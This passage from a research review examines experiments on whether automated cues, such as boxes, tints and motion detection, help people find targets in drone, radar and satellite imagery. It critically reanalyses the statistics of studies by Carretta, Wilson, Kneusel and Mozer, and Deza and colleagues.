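| Workload, weaker aid | 8.3 | 20.3 | 59.7 |
| Workload, stronger aid | 16.5 | 29.6 | 54.3 |

Neither aid improved detection or reduced workload. Watching more feeds significantly reduced detection and increased workload in all three groups. People raised very few false alarms, and the number didn't depend on the aid or on how many feeds they watched.

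Carretta and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the task was too easy, since people without an aid already found 95% of the targets. The second is that the cues were visual, so people still had to scan every feed to see them. They recommend trying sounds or vibrations to guide where the operator looks.

The first explanation fits the results for one feed but not very well for four. The four videos contained 40 targets, and the stronger aid marked 36 of them. If people using it had found all 36 and had searched for the other four as well as the unaided group did, they would have found about 99% of the targets. They found 91%, or 36.5 out of 40. Either they missed almost all of the unmarked targets, or they missed some that the aid had marked with magenta corners.

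Carretta and colleagues don't report cued and uncued targets separately, but the results for the weaker aid help show which kind people missed. That aid marked only 24 of the 40 targets, and people using it found 35.8 on average. Even if they found every cued target, they must have found at least 11.8 of the 16 uncued ones, or 74%. That is at most a fifth below the unaided group's 91.5%, a smaller loss than the one-third drop in the letter search by Moher and colleagues. It therefore seems more likely that people in both aided groups missed some cued targets, perhaps because the corners appeared on a feed they weren't watching. With six people in each group, the experiment can't rule out that people also relied more heavily on the stronger aid and searched less carefully for the targets it left unmarked.

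The low number of false alarms is better evidence. With four feeds, the weaker aid put corners around 20 harmless vehicles in five minutes, and participants rejected nearly all of them. An open tailgate is easy to check, unlike the lookalikes in the experiment by Warden and colleagues.

The statistical tests are another weakness. Carretta and colleagues expected the aid to help and used one-tailed tests, which check for a difference in only one direction. A test in that direction can't establish that an aid does harm, however large the harm is.

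The simulation was also easier than real video. Every scene was set at noon, without interference or overexposure. People found 95% of the targets, compared with around 70% to 80% in the two experiments with real footage. Each trial lasted only five minutes, but Air Force analysts scan live video for long periods and perform differently when tired, according to Mobility Engineering, a trade publication. None of the four experiments tested whether an aid helps most in the third hour of an uneventful watch, or whether people by then stop looking at anything it hasn't marked.

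### The Fraunhofer motion detector

Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, develops software for analysing drone video. In *Pilot study on real-time motion detection in UAS video data*, Hild, Krüger and colleagues (2017) tested one of its functions, an algorithm that detects motion. Ten people looked for moving targets with and without the algorithm, which has to distinguish objects moving over the ground from the apparent movement of everything else as the drone flies past. The researchers also compared selecting targets with a mouse and with an eye tracker, which registers where the person is looking.

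The algorithm combined with gaze input reduced workload and increased correct selections "up to 62%". This could mean that people made up to 62% more correct selections, or that they found up to 62% of the targets, which could be a much smaller improvement. In either case, the benefit came from the algorithm and gaze input together. Gaze input alone can help considerably. Across five experiments with 73 people, Hild found that looking at a moving object and pressing a key was up to 46% faster than using a mouse, with a similar error rate.

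Hild and colleagues measured effectiveness by correct selections, so the increase might only mean that people became more willing to select objects. This is a real possibility with a motion detector, because tall buildings and trees shift against the ground as a drone passes, and the software can mark them as moving objects.

Hild later attributed the higher effectiveness to combining the algorithm's detections with the human expert's ability to recognise objects. This suggests that the algorithm and the expert made partly different errors, which is plausible because a motion detector can analyse the whole picture at once, while a person looks at one part at a time but can tell a vehicle from a swaying tree. The algorithm's main limitation is also predictable, because an analyst who knows that it responds to motion won't expect it to mark a parked truck.

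Learned detectors for drone video are now common, but it is hard to find public experiments since 2021 that compare people watching live video with and without one. Researchers have run such detectors on footage from real searches, but this doesn't measure how cues affect someone watching live. A detector that processes each frame separately may mark a truck, lose it when the camera shakes and then mark it again. Analysts might learn to ignore a flickering box, or it might distract them more than a steady one. None of the experiments in this section tested the effect of flickering boxes, so their results shouldn't be extended to learned detectors without new evidence.

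Even the limits of human performance without an aid are poorly known. In *Determining Human Perceptual Envelope in Fixed Wing UAV Surveillance*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2024) wrote that they knew of no earlier work that quantified how hard it is to detect and recognise targets in drone video, particularly at the extremes. The Air Force's measurements of time on screen are a partial exception, as are Turner's infrared results from piloted aircraft. Without such measurements, an experimenter can easily choose a task that people already do too well for an aid to help, as Carretta and colleagues did.

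### Infrared and laser images

Janson, See and colleagues (1998) ran an infrared counterpart to the 1997 radar experiment. According to Carretta and colleagues, cues again made observers more confident but didn't improve their accuracy or sensitivity. Both research teams concluded that an aid would be most useful when viewing conditions are too poor for people to find targets effectively by themselves.

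The radar results offer little support for this idea, although it seems reasonable. Accuracy did not improve even among the scattered pines, where the aid also put boxes on the clutter that confused people. An aid can help in poor viewing conditions only if it finds targets that the person would miss, which is more likely if it uses different evidence than the person does.

The last of the four experiments by Carretta and colleagues used simulated laser radar, which scans an object with laser beams and builds a three-dimensional picture from the echoes. Twelve men identified targets from still pictures showing the top, side, front and back, decided which were high priority, and assigned 4, 8 or 16 flying munitions to attack them. They directed each munition separately in one condition, while in the other, software coordinated the munitions so they would all strike at nearly the same time.

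The software reduced workload and cut planning time by a third with 16 munitions and by about two-fifths with four or eight. With 16 munitions, the men attacked an average of 12.3 high-priority targets with the software and 12.5 without it, which was not a statistically significant difference. They had to recognise the targets themselves in both conditions, so the experiment didn't test whether a recognition aid would improve their judgement. It does suggest that an operator overloaded by several drones may benefit more from software that takes over the flying and timing than from extra marks on the screen, which didn't reduce workload in the simulated city.

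### Trust among 22 drone operators

How well people use an aid is thought to depend partly on how much they trust it. Someone who trusts it too much may accept its errors, and someone who trusts it too little may ignore correct cues. Knocton (2020), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Target Recognition System*, a thesis on underwater mine detection, explains that designers usually set such systems to mark anything that might be a target, because missing a mine is so dangerous. This produces many false alarms, which tend to reduce both trust and reliance.

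Earlier experiments had generally found that people trust a more reliable aid more. Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, tried to reproduce this finding at a US Army laboratory, using the Army's simulator for its Shadow and Gray Eagle drones. They wanted a dependable way to create high and low trust so they could later study how fatigue affects trust.

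The participants were 22 qualified Army drone operators with about six years of experience on average, so they were much closer to real users than the base employees in the Air Force experiments. In a one-hour simulated mission, their main task was to look for an important target in a busy civilian area. Their second task was to try out a new aid that reported the locations of armoured personnel carriers. The operators had to confirm or deny that a vehicle was at each location.

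Eleven operators had a mock aid with 90% accuracy, and the other eleven had one with 70%. The errors were false alerts, in which the aid marked a vehicle where there was none, so the experiment didn't test how operators respond to an aid that misses targets.

Afterwards, the operators completed two standard questionnaires about trust in automation, and neither showed a significant difference between the groups. For one questionnaire, Wilson and colleagues report a t statistic of 3.0 with a p-value of 0.77. These are inconsistent, because a t of 3.0 with 22 people would be highly significant. The correct t is almost certainly 0.30, with the decimal point misplaced, since that value matches both the p-value and their statement that the effect was below 0.2.

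The 0.2 is a Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. (It is unrelated to the d' of signal detection theory.) Wilson and colleagues expected a d of 1.0, based on earlier work, and planned to recruit 34 people, but pandemic restrictions stopped them at 22. With eleven people in each group, a standard two-tailed test has about a 60% chance of detecting an effect of 1.0 and about a 20% chance of detecting one of 0.5.

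With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about −0.8 to 1.0, which is more informative than the lack of significance. The result is evidence against an effect larger than the one Wilson and colleagues expected. But it is compatible with a moderate increase in trust, no change, or a moderate decrease, so it can't establish that reliability doesn't affect trust. The researchers needed to know whether they could build further experiments on this procedure, and the result shows that it wasn't dependable enough with this many people.

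The operators may have noticed the difference in accuracy. Those with the more accurate aid agreed more strongly that it analysed problems consistently, and that when uncertain they believed the system rather than themselves. However, these were only two questions among many, and a few will differ between groups by chance.

Wilson and colleagues place more weight on an analysis of fatigue. The operators had arrived in the evening after more than twelve hours on duty, and the researchers divided them into three levels of tiredness. The difference in trust between the two aids was largest among the most tired operators, so the researchers conclude that tired people depend more on a system's accuracy when deciding how far to trust it. The analysis splits 22 people into six groups, averaging fewer than four each, so one or two unusual operators could have produced the pattern. The fatigue ratings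 were also taken after the mission, when an hour of checking false alerts might itself have tired someone. The idea is worth testing in a larger experiment, but this evidence for it is very weak.

The design may also have made it hard to create a difference in trust. Each operator used only one of the aids and had nothing to compare it with. Over ten alerts, the two versions would differ by an average of only two false alerts. Operators could also check every alert themselves, and a false alert that causes only a short detour may not reduce trust much.

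Questionnaires about trust can miss changes in how people search. When Monfort varied the type of error and the distance of the targets in the vehicle search described earlier, performance changed a good deal but reported trust and workload changed less, so he suggested that people may not notice how an aid affects them. The equal trust scores in the Army experiment therefore don't rule out differences in behaviour. Wilson and colleagues recorded the screens to count how often operators clicked on the locations the aid suggested, which would have tested reliance more directly, but they report no results from those counts.

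## Searching satellite photographs with a neural network's highlights

Most of the participants described so far, including the Army's drone operators, worked with a mock aid. Kneusel and Mozer gave people the output of a real neural network, whose errors nobody had planned. Their seven experiments, all with paid online workers, explore graded tints and shades (soft highlighting) as an alternative to boxes (hard highlighting). The first four used handwritten digits and simulated classifiers, before the last three moved to satellite photographs and the real network.

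Hard highlighting discards information, because candidates that score 0.51 and 0.99 get identical boxes. In the third digit experiment, 41 people did the search for handwritten 2s described earlier, helped by weak simulated classifiers. The soft version shaded each digit according to its score, while the hard version made digits above 0.5 equally dark and the rest equally pale. People found the 2s faster with the soft version, by about 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. Since both versions used darkness, the advantage probably came from seeing the scores.

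The digits were easy to tell apart, though, and the simulated classifiers made their errors at random. A real network's errors depend on the picture. Kneusel and Mozer point out that highlighting is unlikely to help if the network and the person miss the same targets.

### From patch scores to tints and boxes

The target was a McDonald's restaurant. The researchers used a public database of the chain's coordinates to download satellite photographs of 2,992 restaurants, leaving out any that didn't follow the classic design. They also downloaded ten times as many photographs of nearby places with no restaurant in view. They converted all the photographs to greyscale because analysts mostly work with greyscale images. Each photograph was 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, and a restaurant with part of its car park fitted into a patch of 100 by 100.

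The detector was a convolutional neural network, which slides small learned filters over a picture to pick out features such as edges, then combines those features into larger patterns. It scored each patch from 0 to 1, the estimated probability that the patch contained at least part of a restaurant.

To search a whole photograph, the software scored the patch centred on each pixel and assigned the score to that pixel, producing a map of scores. It skipped pixels within 50 pixels of the edge, where a complete patch wouldn't fit. Neighbouring patches overlap almost completely, so a restaurant tends to produce a cluster of high scores. The software then smoothed the map by replacing each score with a weighted average of the scores around it. The weights followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 pixels. Smoothing weakens isolated high scores but preserves broad clusters.

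For soft highlighting, the software kept each pixel's lightness and added red in proportion to the smoothed score. Pixels with scores near 0 stayed grey and those with scores near 1 became strongly red, with the roofs and roads still visible under the red.

For hard highlighting, the software found the highest-scoring point on the map and drew a red box, 100 pixels wide, around it. It then cleared a slightly larger area of the map, so that boxes wouldn't overlap, and repeated the process until no score of 0.5 or more remained. This produced between two and fifteen boxes per photograph, averaging six.

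### Why an accurate network produces so many false cues

On patches not used in training, the network correctly classified 88.6% of those with a restaurant and 99.5% of those without one. That corresponds to a d' of about 3.8, which is excellent. But the 0.5% false alarm rate is per patch, and a photograph contains many patches.

A photograph divides into 100 patches laid side by side. If 0.5% of them produce a false alarm, there is an average of 0.5 false alarms per photograph, and about four photographs in ten have at least one. But the software moved the patch one pixel at a time, so it examined about 810,000 positions, and 0.5% of those is about 4,000. Most of these false alarms would be adjacent and merge, so the software wouldn't draw thousands of boxes. Still, a roof that doesn't resemble a restaurant when centred in a patch has many chances to resemble one when it is off-centre.

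The actual number of false cues was at least five per photograph, since at most one of the six boxes could mark a restaurant. This is ten times the estimate from 100 separate patches. Kneusel and Mozer don't explain the gap, but the overlapping positions probably account for some of it. The software may also have stretched each map to use the full range of red, which would explain why even the photograph with the fewest boxes had two, but they don't mention this in describing their method.

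A lower threshold would have been worse. At the setting where both error rates were 3%, the network would have detected 97% of restaurant patches, about eight percentage points more, but produced six times as many false alarms.

In the two experiments that included empty photographs, two thirds of the photographs held a restaurant, and the network scored 76% of the restaurants above 0.5. A hundred of these photographs would have about 600 boxes, of which about 51, or one in twelve, marked a restaurant. In the 1997 radar experiment, the proportion was one in six. If only one photograph in a hundred held a restaurant, as might be more typical of an analyst's work, about one box in 800 would be right. The accuracy per patch would be the same whether restaurants were common or rare, so it is a poor guide to what an analyst will see on the screen. The number of false cues per image, or per square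 kilometre, is much more informative.

### Searching with a buzzer after each wrong click

In the fifth experiment, every photograph contained one restaurant, and people clicked until they found it. A buzzer sounded after each wrong click. The 84 participants each used two of the three displays (boxes, red tint and no highlights), with 17 photographs for each display. Of the 289 people who enrolled, 100 quit and the researchers rejected 105 for switching to another browser window, so those who finished were unusually persistent.

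People who used both the tint and the plain photographs typically found the restaurant in 5.4 seconds with the tint and 9.7 without it. Those who used both kinds of highlighting took 5.2 seconds with the tint and 7.4 with boxes.

The sixth experiment added photographs that contained no restaurant and a "No restaurant present" button, so people could now miss a target. Ninety people searched 36 photographs each, twelve with each display. The buzzer still sounded after a wrong click, and the search continued. In the seventh experiment, also with 90 people, participants could submit only one location per photograph and afterwards learned whether it was correct.

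| | No highlights | Boxes | Red tint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth experiment: wrong clicks per photograph | 7.6 | 6.1 | 3.6 |
| Sixth: restaurants found | 43.9% | 62.8% | 70.7% |
| Sixth: time spent on an empty photograph | 9.4 s | 9.6 s | 11.3 s |
| Seventh: restaurants found | 18% | 29% | 34% |
| Seventh: d', all participants pooled | 1.90 | 2.49 | 2.70 |

In the sixth experiment, both kinds of highlighting improved detection a great deal, and the tint improved it more. All the differences in detection were statistically significant. The tint also made people spend about two seconds longer on empty photographs, which could seriously slow an analyst whose photographs are nearly all empty.

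The comparison between boxes and tint is harder to interpret than the one in the digit experiment, because the two highlights differed in form as well as in the information they conveyed. Kneusel and Mozer also tested only one threshold for the boxes. A stricter threshold would have removed many false boxes and some correct ones, and might have narrowed the gap between boxes and tint.

People also made poor use of the boxes. There was no penalty for wrong clicks except lost time, and someone who clicked on every box would have found about 76% of the restaurants. People with boxes found 63%, and even those with the tint found only 71%. They must have given up on some photographs without trying every box. Something similar probably happened in the Air Force's simulated city, where people seem to have missed vehicles that the aid had marked.

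### Restaurants without a box

About a quarter of the restaurants scored below 0.5, and these are the best available test of how boxes affect people's ability to find uncued targets. The three participants in each group searched the same photographs with different displays, so the researchers could compare people with and without boxes on the targets that the network had missed. The 1997 radar analysis lacked this comparison.

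Kneusel and Mozer found no significant difference between boxes and no highlights on these restaurants (p = 0.54), though they had expected the boxes to hurt performance. They describe a 2001 experiment by Zheng and colleagues in which certified radiologists did better with an aid that marked 90% of targets and made one false mark for every two images. With less accurate aids, the radiologists did worse, mainly because they missed more of the unmarked targets. The restaurant network had a lower hit rate than the most accurate aid in that experiment and made at least ten times as many false marks.

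The drawback may not have appeared because so many of the boxes were false. If someone checked every box and heard only buzzers, there was still about a one in three chance that a restaurant was elsewhere. It therefore made more sense to keep looking than in the letter search by Moher and colleagues, where the circle was mostly accurate and the chance was one in five.

The time people spent on empty photographs is consistent with this. People with boxes didn't stop any sooner than people without highlights, whereas the mostly accurate circle did make people stop sooner in the letter search. People with boxes may still have searched the unmarked ground less, because checking six boxes takes up some of those ten seconds. Kneusel and Mozer didn't record eye movements, which would have shown whether they did. *Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search* (2019) lists eye movements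 among its measures of people searching with a detector's boxes.

The instructions may also have helped. In the fifth experiment, the researchers told people that the computer wasn't perfect and that the restaurant might lie outside all the boxes. *The message matters*, a study of cancer detection, cites earlier work by Kunar and Watson in which people searched more thoroughly when they believed the aid was less accurate.

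These results do not rule out harm from the boxes. Each person saw only eight restaurants per display, of which about two scored below 0.5. The degrees of freedom in the published test imply that about eleven of the 90 people saw no such low-scoring restaurants. With roughly 170 searches for these restaurants per display, the boxes would have had to reduce detection by about ten percentage points to produce a statistically significant difference. If people without highlights found low-scoring restaurants about as often as higher-scoring ones, a drop of that size would be nearly a quarter of their detections. The experiment would probably not have detected a smaller loss, which could still matter a great deal in practice.

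The buzzer in the sixth experiment further weakens the evidence because it prevented one kind of missed target. A person who clicked on a false box learned at once that it was false and went on searching. An analyst who accepts a false cue gets no such correction and may move on to the next image without finding the real target.

With the tint, people found significantly more of these low-scoring restaurants than with boxes or no highlights. This is an advantage of soft highlighting, but it isn't evidence about uncued targets, because a restaurant that scores 0.4 gets no box but is still weakly cued by a visible tint. The older finding is about uncued targets, which here are the restaurants that score near zero and stay grey. The researchers don't report results for those separately.

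### One answer per photograph

The seventh experiment is closer to an analyst's situation because people had to commit to an answer before learning whether it was right. They found 18% of the restaurants without highlights, 29% with the boxes and 34% with the tint. The 18% is less than half the corresponding figure for the sixth experiment, which used the same photographs and number of trials, so much of the earlier success must have come from clicking on one building after another until the buzzer stopped.

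Both kinds of highlighting also led people to mark a location on more of the empty photographs, which agrees with the older finding that people accept false cues. Boxes and tint didn't differ significantly in this respect. Since correct answers and false alarms both increased, the researchers needed d' to compare the displays.

The difficulty is that an empty photograph offers many chances to be wrong. A person who clicks on one building has also correctly rejected all the others. Kneusel and Mozer therefore converted the false alarm rate per photograph into a rate per patch:

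F(patch) = 1 − [1 − F(image)]^(1/P)

P is the number of places where a target could be, taken here as 100, the number of patches that fit side by side. The formula assumes that people judge each patch independently and with the same error rate. Suppose people mark something on 20% of empty photographs and find 34% of the restaurants. The rate per patch is then about 0.0022, and d' = z(0.34) − z(0.0022) = −0.41 + 2.84 = 2.43. With the unconverted rate of 20%, d' would be only 0.43. The choice of P is somewhat arbitrary, but changing it raises or lowers d' in every condition together, so it doesn't affect which display scores highest.

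A second problem is that each person saw only four empty photographs and eight restaurants per display, so many had no false alarms or no hits. Because z of 0 is minus infinity, the researchers added one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each person's counts before calculating individual d'. On this measure, both kinds of highlighting were clearly better than none, but the tint's advantage over boxes was borderline (p = 0.057). Choosing the size of the adjustment with a statistical test instead gave p = 0.045. The evidence that the tint is better than boxes therefore comes mainly from the fifth and sixth experiments.

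### Whether the person and the network together beat either alone

Kneusel and Mozer compared people with the network by adjusting the network's threshold to match people's false alarm rate, which gave it a d' of 2.19. Matching the hit rate instead gave it 1.97. People scored 1.90 without highlights, slightly worse than the network, but 2.49 with boxes and 2.70 with the tint, better than either people or the network alone. This is the most important result in the paper, because an aid is hard to justify if the software would do better without the analyst.

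However, the published numbers are inconsistent. Finding 34% of the restaurants instead of 18% raises z(H) from −0.92 to −0.41, which adds 0.50 to d'. Any increase in false alarms reduces d', so the tint should have raised it by less than 0.50, but the reported rise is 0.80. For the boxes, the largest possible rise is 0.36 and the reported one is 0.59. No value of P removes the discrepancy. The researchers may have counted false alarms differently for this calculation, for example by including wrong clicks on photographs that did contain a restaurant, but they don't say so.

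People almost certainly did better with highlights than without them. To cancel the extra detections with the tint, false alarms would have to rise from, say, 20% of empty photographs to 62%, but the researchers plot all these rates on a scale that ends at 50%. It is less certain that people with highlights did better than the network alone. If the score of 1.90 for people without highlights is correct, the true scores are below 2.26 with boxes and below 2.40 with the tint. The network scored 1.97 to 2.19, so the combination might be only slightly better than the network, or no better.

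The network's d' was 3.8 on separate patches but only about 2 on whole photographs, probably because the formula assumes 100 chances for a false alarm per photograph, while the network had about 810,000 overlapping ones. This doesn't make the comparison unfair, because an analyst cares about errors per photograph. But it means that a better way of combining overlapping scores could have improved the network considerably without any human help.

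The fifth experiment provides some separate evidence that people and the network made mostly different errors. The correlation between the network's score for a restaurant and the time people took to find it was −0.43 with the tint and −0.25 with boxes, as expected if people were following the highlights. Without highlights, it was only −0.09, so people were hardly any slower to find restaurants that the network scored poorly. However, search times vary a lot for other reasons, such as where a person happens to look first, and this would hide part of any real relationship.

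Kneusel and Mozer offer a plausible reason. The network inspected every patch equally closely and was probably better at the fine detail of roofs and car parks. But it couldn't use anything outside the patch, whereas people know that fast-food restaurants tend to stand on major roads and at intersections. A detector that uses more of the surroundings might complement people less, even if it is more accurate.

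### How far the results apply to analysts

The participants were novices earning about eight dollars an hour, and without help they found fewer than one restaurant in five. That left an aid much more room to improve performance than in the Air Force's simulated city, where detection was nearly perfect. Kneusel and Mozer leave open how much experts would benefit. They also cite a large study of practising radiologists by Lehman and colleagues (2016), in which computer-aided detection didn't improve the diagnostic accuracy of mammography on any measure.

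The target was also unusually easy to search for. Restaurants of one chain look alike, nobody tries to hide them, and the researchers had removed the atypical ones. Two thirds of the photographs in the last two experiments contained a restaurant from the chain, so people had good reason to keep looking. Real targets are much rarer, and *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) explains that people miss a high proportion of rare targets. In one of Kunar's experiments, people missed fewer cancers when they searched each image before seeing the aid's cues than when the cues appeared with the image, and they raised no more false alarms. Nobody in the satellite experiments had the chance to search before seeing the highlights.

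The network was small even for 2016, with two convolutional layers and two more that combined their output. Many later detectors take in a whole picture and draw boxes around objects in a single pass. But according to *Addressing Visual Search in Open and Closed Set Settings*, very high-resolution satellite images are too large for the standard versions, so engineers have to shrink them or cut them into tiles. Shrinking loses small objects, and each added tile can produce false cues, so even a low error rate per tile can leave many false cues on the screen.

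Soft highlighting seems to have had little follow-up in overhead imagery. A University of Colorado page for Kneusel and Mozer's paper lists only 16 citations. In the closest parallel, from the same year, Cunningham and colleagues had people search clusters of coloured dots surrounded by rings. Rings whose shading followed the aid's score helped more than rings that were either present or absent. This supports the general idea, though searching artificial dots is even further from an analyst's work than searching for restaurants.

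Later research on how people use a detector's scores is less encouraging. Jones, Trumbo and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Impact of Algorithm Confidence Ratings on Human Decision Making*, compared several ways of assigning confidence scores in a visual search task. Random scores probably harmed performance, while meaningful scores seemed to keep people accurate over time better than no scores did. But people did no better with appropriate scores than with scores that were consistently too high or too low. They may mainly use scores to rank candidates, in which case a tint would work as long as the better candidates were redder. That would reassure designers, because learned detectors often give scores that are too high.

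More information from an aid can also make people perform worse. In *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, people looking for signs of cancer had a lower d' and were more willing to report a cancer when the aid was more transparent. The effect on d' was small, explaining about 1% of its variation. A tint is much simpler, but it has a related weakness because it shows how high the network's score is, not why. If the network gives the wrong roof a high score, the analyst sees the same deep red patch as on a correct one.

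## Looking for armed people with an object detector, with eye tracking

Kneusel and Mozer didn't record eye movements, which can show whether boxes make people look less at the rest of an image. In *Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search*, Arturo Deza, Amit Surana and Miguel Eckstein used an eye tracker in a similar experiment with a more elaborate neural network. Their observers looked for people holding weapons in computer-rendered outdoor scenes, with or without coloured boxes from the network.

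Deza and colleagues pasted 20 people into each of 120 scenes and made four versions of every scene, with zero to three of the 20 people armed. Nobody was armed in 37.5% of trials, one person was armed in another 37.5%, and two or three were armed in the remaining 25%. The published results cover only the smallest human figures. In one example, a person is about 20 pixels wide and 41 high, so a weapon takes up very few pixels.

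The researchers placed people at random, avoiding only strong edges and other people, so knowing where people usually stand was little help. In the satellite search, however, knowing where restaurants usually are was probably an advantage.

Observers reported how many armed people they had seen. The people then disappeared, leaving a box at each of the 20 places, and observers clicked on the boxes where the armed people had been. Some errors may therefore have been failures of memory.

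The 120 observers each completed two 20-minute sessions. Of the four groups of 30, one worked without the aid in both sessions, one had it in both, one had it only in the first, and one had it only in the second. The researchers included the groups that never switched to measure how much people improve with practice alone. They asked everyone to get through as many images as possible without becoming careless. Observers got feedback on only three practice images per session, so they had little chance to learn what kinds of mistakes the detector made.

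### A detector that also labels harmless people

The network was a Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector that works in two stages. A convolutional network turns the picture into a grid of learned features, and a smaller network slides over this grid and proposes rectangles that may contain an object. The second stage uses the features inside each rectangle to score it for every class of object the detector was trained to recognize and to adjust its edges. Where several rectangles overlap on the same object, the software keeps the one with the highest score.

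Deza and colleagues first trained the network on general photographs and then on pictures of 20 people, ten armed and ten unarmed, at three sizes and seven rotations. They stopped training early, partly to keep the detector imperfect so they could compare observers who did better than it with those who did worse.

The aid drew a red box around anyone the detector classed as armed and a blue one around anyone it classed as unarmed. It drew no box if the detector's score was below 0.8. An armed person could therefore have a red box, a blue box or none. A blue box on an armed person could do more harm than no box, because it labels the person as unarmed.

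Every box was on a person, so the only possible false cue was a red box on someone unarmed. The detector's average scores imply that it put red boxes on about 79% of the armed people and 2.5% of the unarmed ones, or roughly 0.74 correct red boxes and 0.48 wrong ones per image. About three red boxes in five were therefore right, a much higher proportion than in the radar and satellite experiments, where most boxes marked clutter or the wrong building. Among the people without a red box, only about one in a hundred was armed.

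### Search errors and recognition errors

The eyes jump from point to point across a picture, and the brief rests between jumps are called fixations. People see fine detail only near the centre of their gaze, so they have to look almost directly at a small figure to tell whether it is armed. An eye tracker records the fixations, which lets researchers divide missed targets into search errors, where the person never looks at the target, and recognition errors, where they look at it but judge it harmless.

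The method comes from radiology. According to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, Kundel and Nodine classed a missed nodule on a chest X-ray as a search error if the radiologist never looked within 2.8 degrees of it. They divided the other misses by whether the gaze had rested there for more than 600 milliseconds, on the theory that a longer look meant the radiologist had noticed something but dismissed it. About 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% followed a short look and 45% followed a long one. These shares depend heavily on the task. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* describes a study of simulated flights through the colon with almost no search errors.

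Cues could cause people to miss targets in different ways. If boxes draw attention away from unmarked ground, people should make more search errors there. Recognition errors should increase if people look at an armed person but trust the blue box. Advice to search the whole image before looking at the cues might prevent search errors, but it wouldn't help someone who looks at the target and then defers to the label.

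Deza and colleagues found no significant difference in search errors with and without the aid. The cues could still have narrowed people's search, because the totals combine all the armed people, whether or not the detector identified them as armed. Red boxes could have led people to some targets they would otherwise never have looked at, while people overlooked more of the unmarked ones. However, the aid was unlikely to narrow the search much, because blue boxes showed the locations of many people whom the detector had classed as harmless.

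In images that contained an armed person, people's gaze typically came within about one degree of one by the third fixation when they had the aid, and later when they didn't. This fits the other evidence that cues attract attention, but it mainly reflects targets with red boxes, because the large majority of targets had them. The researchers show the difference only in a plot of the first five fixations and report no statistical test.

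### Fewer false alarms and a modest gain in d'

Deza and colleagues divided the observers into a stronger group, who had found a larger share of the targets than the detector in their first session, and a weaker group, who had found a smaller share. False alarms fell significantly with the aid in both groups. The weaker group may also have made fewer recognition errors, but this result fell just short of significance (p = 0.058).

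They also report each group's average d' and a measure of bias, λ = −z(F), where F is the false alarm rate. Since d' = z(H) − z(F), the hit rate H follows from z(H) = d' − λ. For weaker observers without the aid, for example, d' was 2.42 and λ was 1.83, which gives a false alarm rate of 3.4% and a hit rate of 72%. The percentages below are approximate because they come from averages.

| | d' | Armed people found | Unarmed people reported as armed |
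|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger observers, no aid | 2.84 | 85% | 3.4% |
| Stronger observers, with aid | 3.13 | 88% | 2.6% |
| Weaker observers, no aid | 2.42 | 72% | 3.4% |
| Weaker observers, with aid | 2.62 | 73% | 2.3% |
| Detector alone | 2.78 | 79% | 2.5% |

Weaker observers improved almost entirely by raising fewer false alarms. For this group at least, that makes it hard to accept the researchers' suggestion that people did better because they looked at a target sooner. Looking at armed people sooner should help an observer find more of them, but it wouldn't by itself stop the observer from reporting unarmed people. The blue boxes are a more likely cause, since they give an unsure observer a reason to leave someone out.

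Even with the aid, weaker observers found fewer armed people than the detector had marked in red, so they must have missed or rejected at least one in thirteen of the correctly marked targets. People also failed to use some correct cues in the satellite search.

The experiment is compatible with the improvement in d' shown in the table, a smaller one, or none. Deza and colleagues compared second sessions with and without the aid, between groups whose first sessions had been alike, and found no significant change in d'. This comparison is cleaner than the pooled averages in the table. But if they ran it separately for stronger and weaker observers, as they did for bias, it included only about 13 stronger observers with the aid and 13 without, and would probably have missed a moderate gain.

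The evidence on false alarms is stronger. In the same kind of comparison, stronger observers had a bias of 2.09 with the aid and 1.79 without it, a significant difference. These values correspond to false alarm rates of 1.8% with the aid and 3.7% without it. The paper labels both bias averages as aided, apparently by mistake.

### Whether the aid helps stronger observers more

Deza and colleagues conclude that how much an aid helps depends on how the observer's ability compares with the detector's. In their data, the stronger observers did better than the detector, while the weaker ones did worse than it even with its help. If this is right, an organisation whose analysts are weaker than its detector might get better results by relying on the detector alone.

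The way they formed the groups undermines this conclusion. A score from one session reflects luck as well as skill, so observers who score above a cut-off tend to score lower in the next session, and those below it tend to score higher (regression to the mean). Among observers who began without the aid, this would make the aid look helpful to weaker observers and harmful to stronger ones, even if the boxes had no effect. Among those who began with the aid, it would do the reverse. Combining the two orders should remove much of this distortion from the comparison of aided and unaided sessions.

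The researchers classed people as stronger because they had beaten the detector's hit rate, then included those same sessions in the averages that show stronger people beating the detector. Some of the difference therefore comes from how the researchers grouped people.

Half of the observers also had the aid in the session that determined their group, so someone of average ability could be classed as strong or weak depending on whether they made good use of the boxes or ignored them. This could explain why the stronger group gained more from the aid, 0.29 against 0.20. That difference is small, though, at about half its standard error if the margins in the paper are standard errors. A separate test of everyone's ability before the experiment would have avoided these problems.

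The weaker observers may also have been less careful rather than less able. In the aided sessions they averaged 9.1 seconds per image, less than half a second for each person shown, while the stronger observers averaged 14.4 seconds. The aid significantly reduced the weaker group's viewing time but had no overall effect on the stronger group's. The researchers had asked for both speed and accuracy, and some observers may have put speed first.

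### How often people accepted a wrong label

The drop in false alarms may not contradict the older finding that people accept false cues. The total can fall even if observers often accept wrong red boxes, and Deza and colleagues don't report how often they did.

The total number of false alarms doesn't show how often the aid's wrong red boxes misled observers. Without the aid, observers made about 0.65 false alarms per image. Suppose that with the aid they accepted half of the wrong red boxes, which would produce 0.24 false alarms per image, and reported 1.2% of the other unarmed people, which would produce another 0.22. The total would be 0.46, close to what both groups achieved, even though the aid would have badly misled observers about a few people, since they would have accepted wrong red boxes far more often than they reported unarmed people without it. If they instead accepted only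 a tenth of the wrong red boxes and reported 2.2% of the other unarmed people, the total would again be 0.46, but the aid would hardly have misled them.

The detector put red boxes on only 79% of the armed people, but the stronger observers found 88%, so they must have found at least two-fifths of those without a red box. The weaker observers' total is low enough that they may have found none of them. The totals don't show whether either group would have found more without the aid, or whether a blue box did more harm than no box.

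The arrangement of the boxes also limits how far the results apply to false cues in general. The observers never had to reject boxes on rocks, shadows and bushes, as an analyst using a real detector may have to. Checking such boxes takes time even when they are easy to reject.

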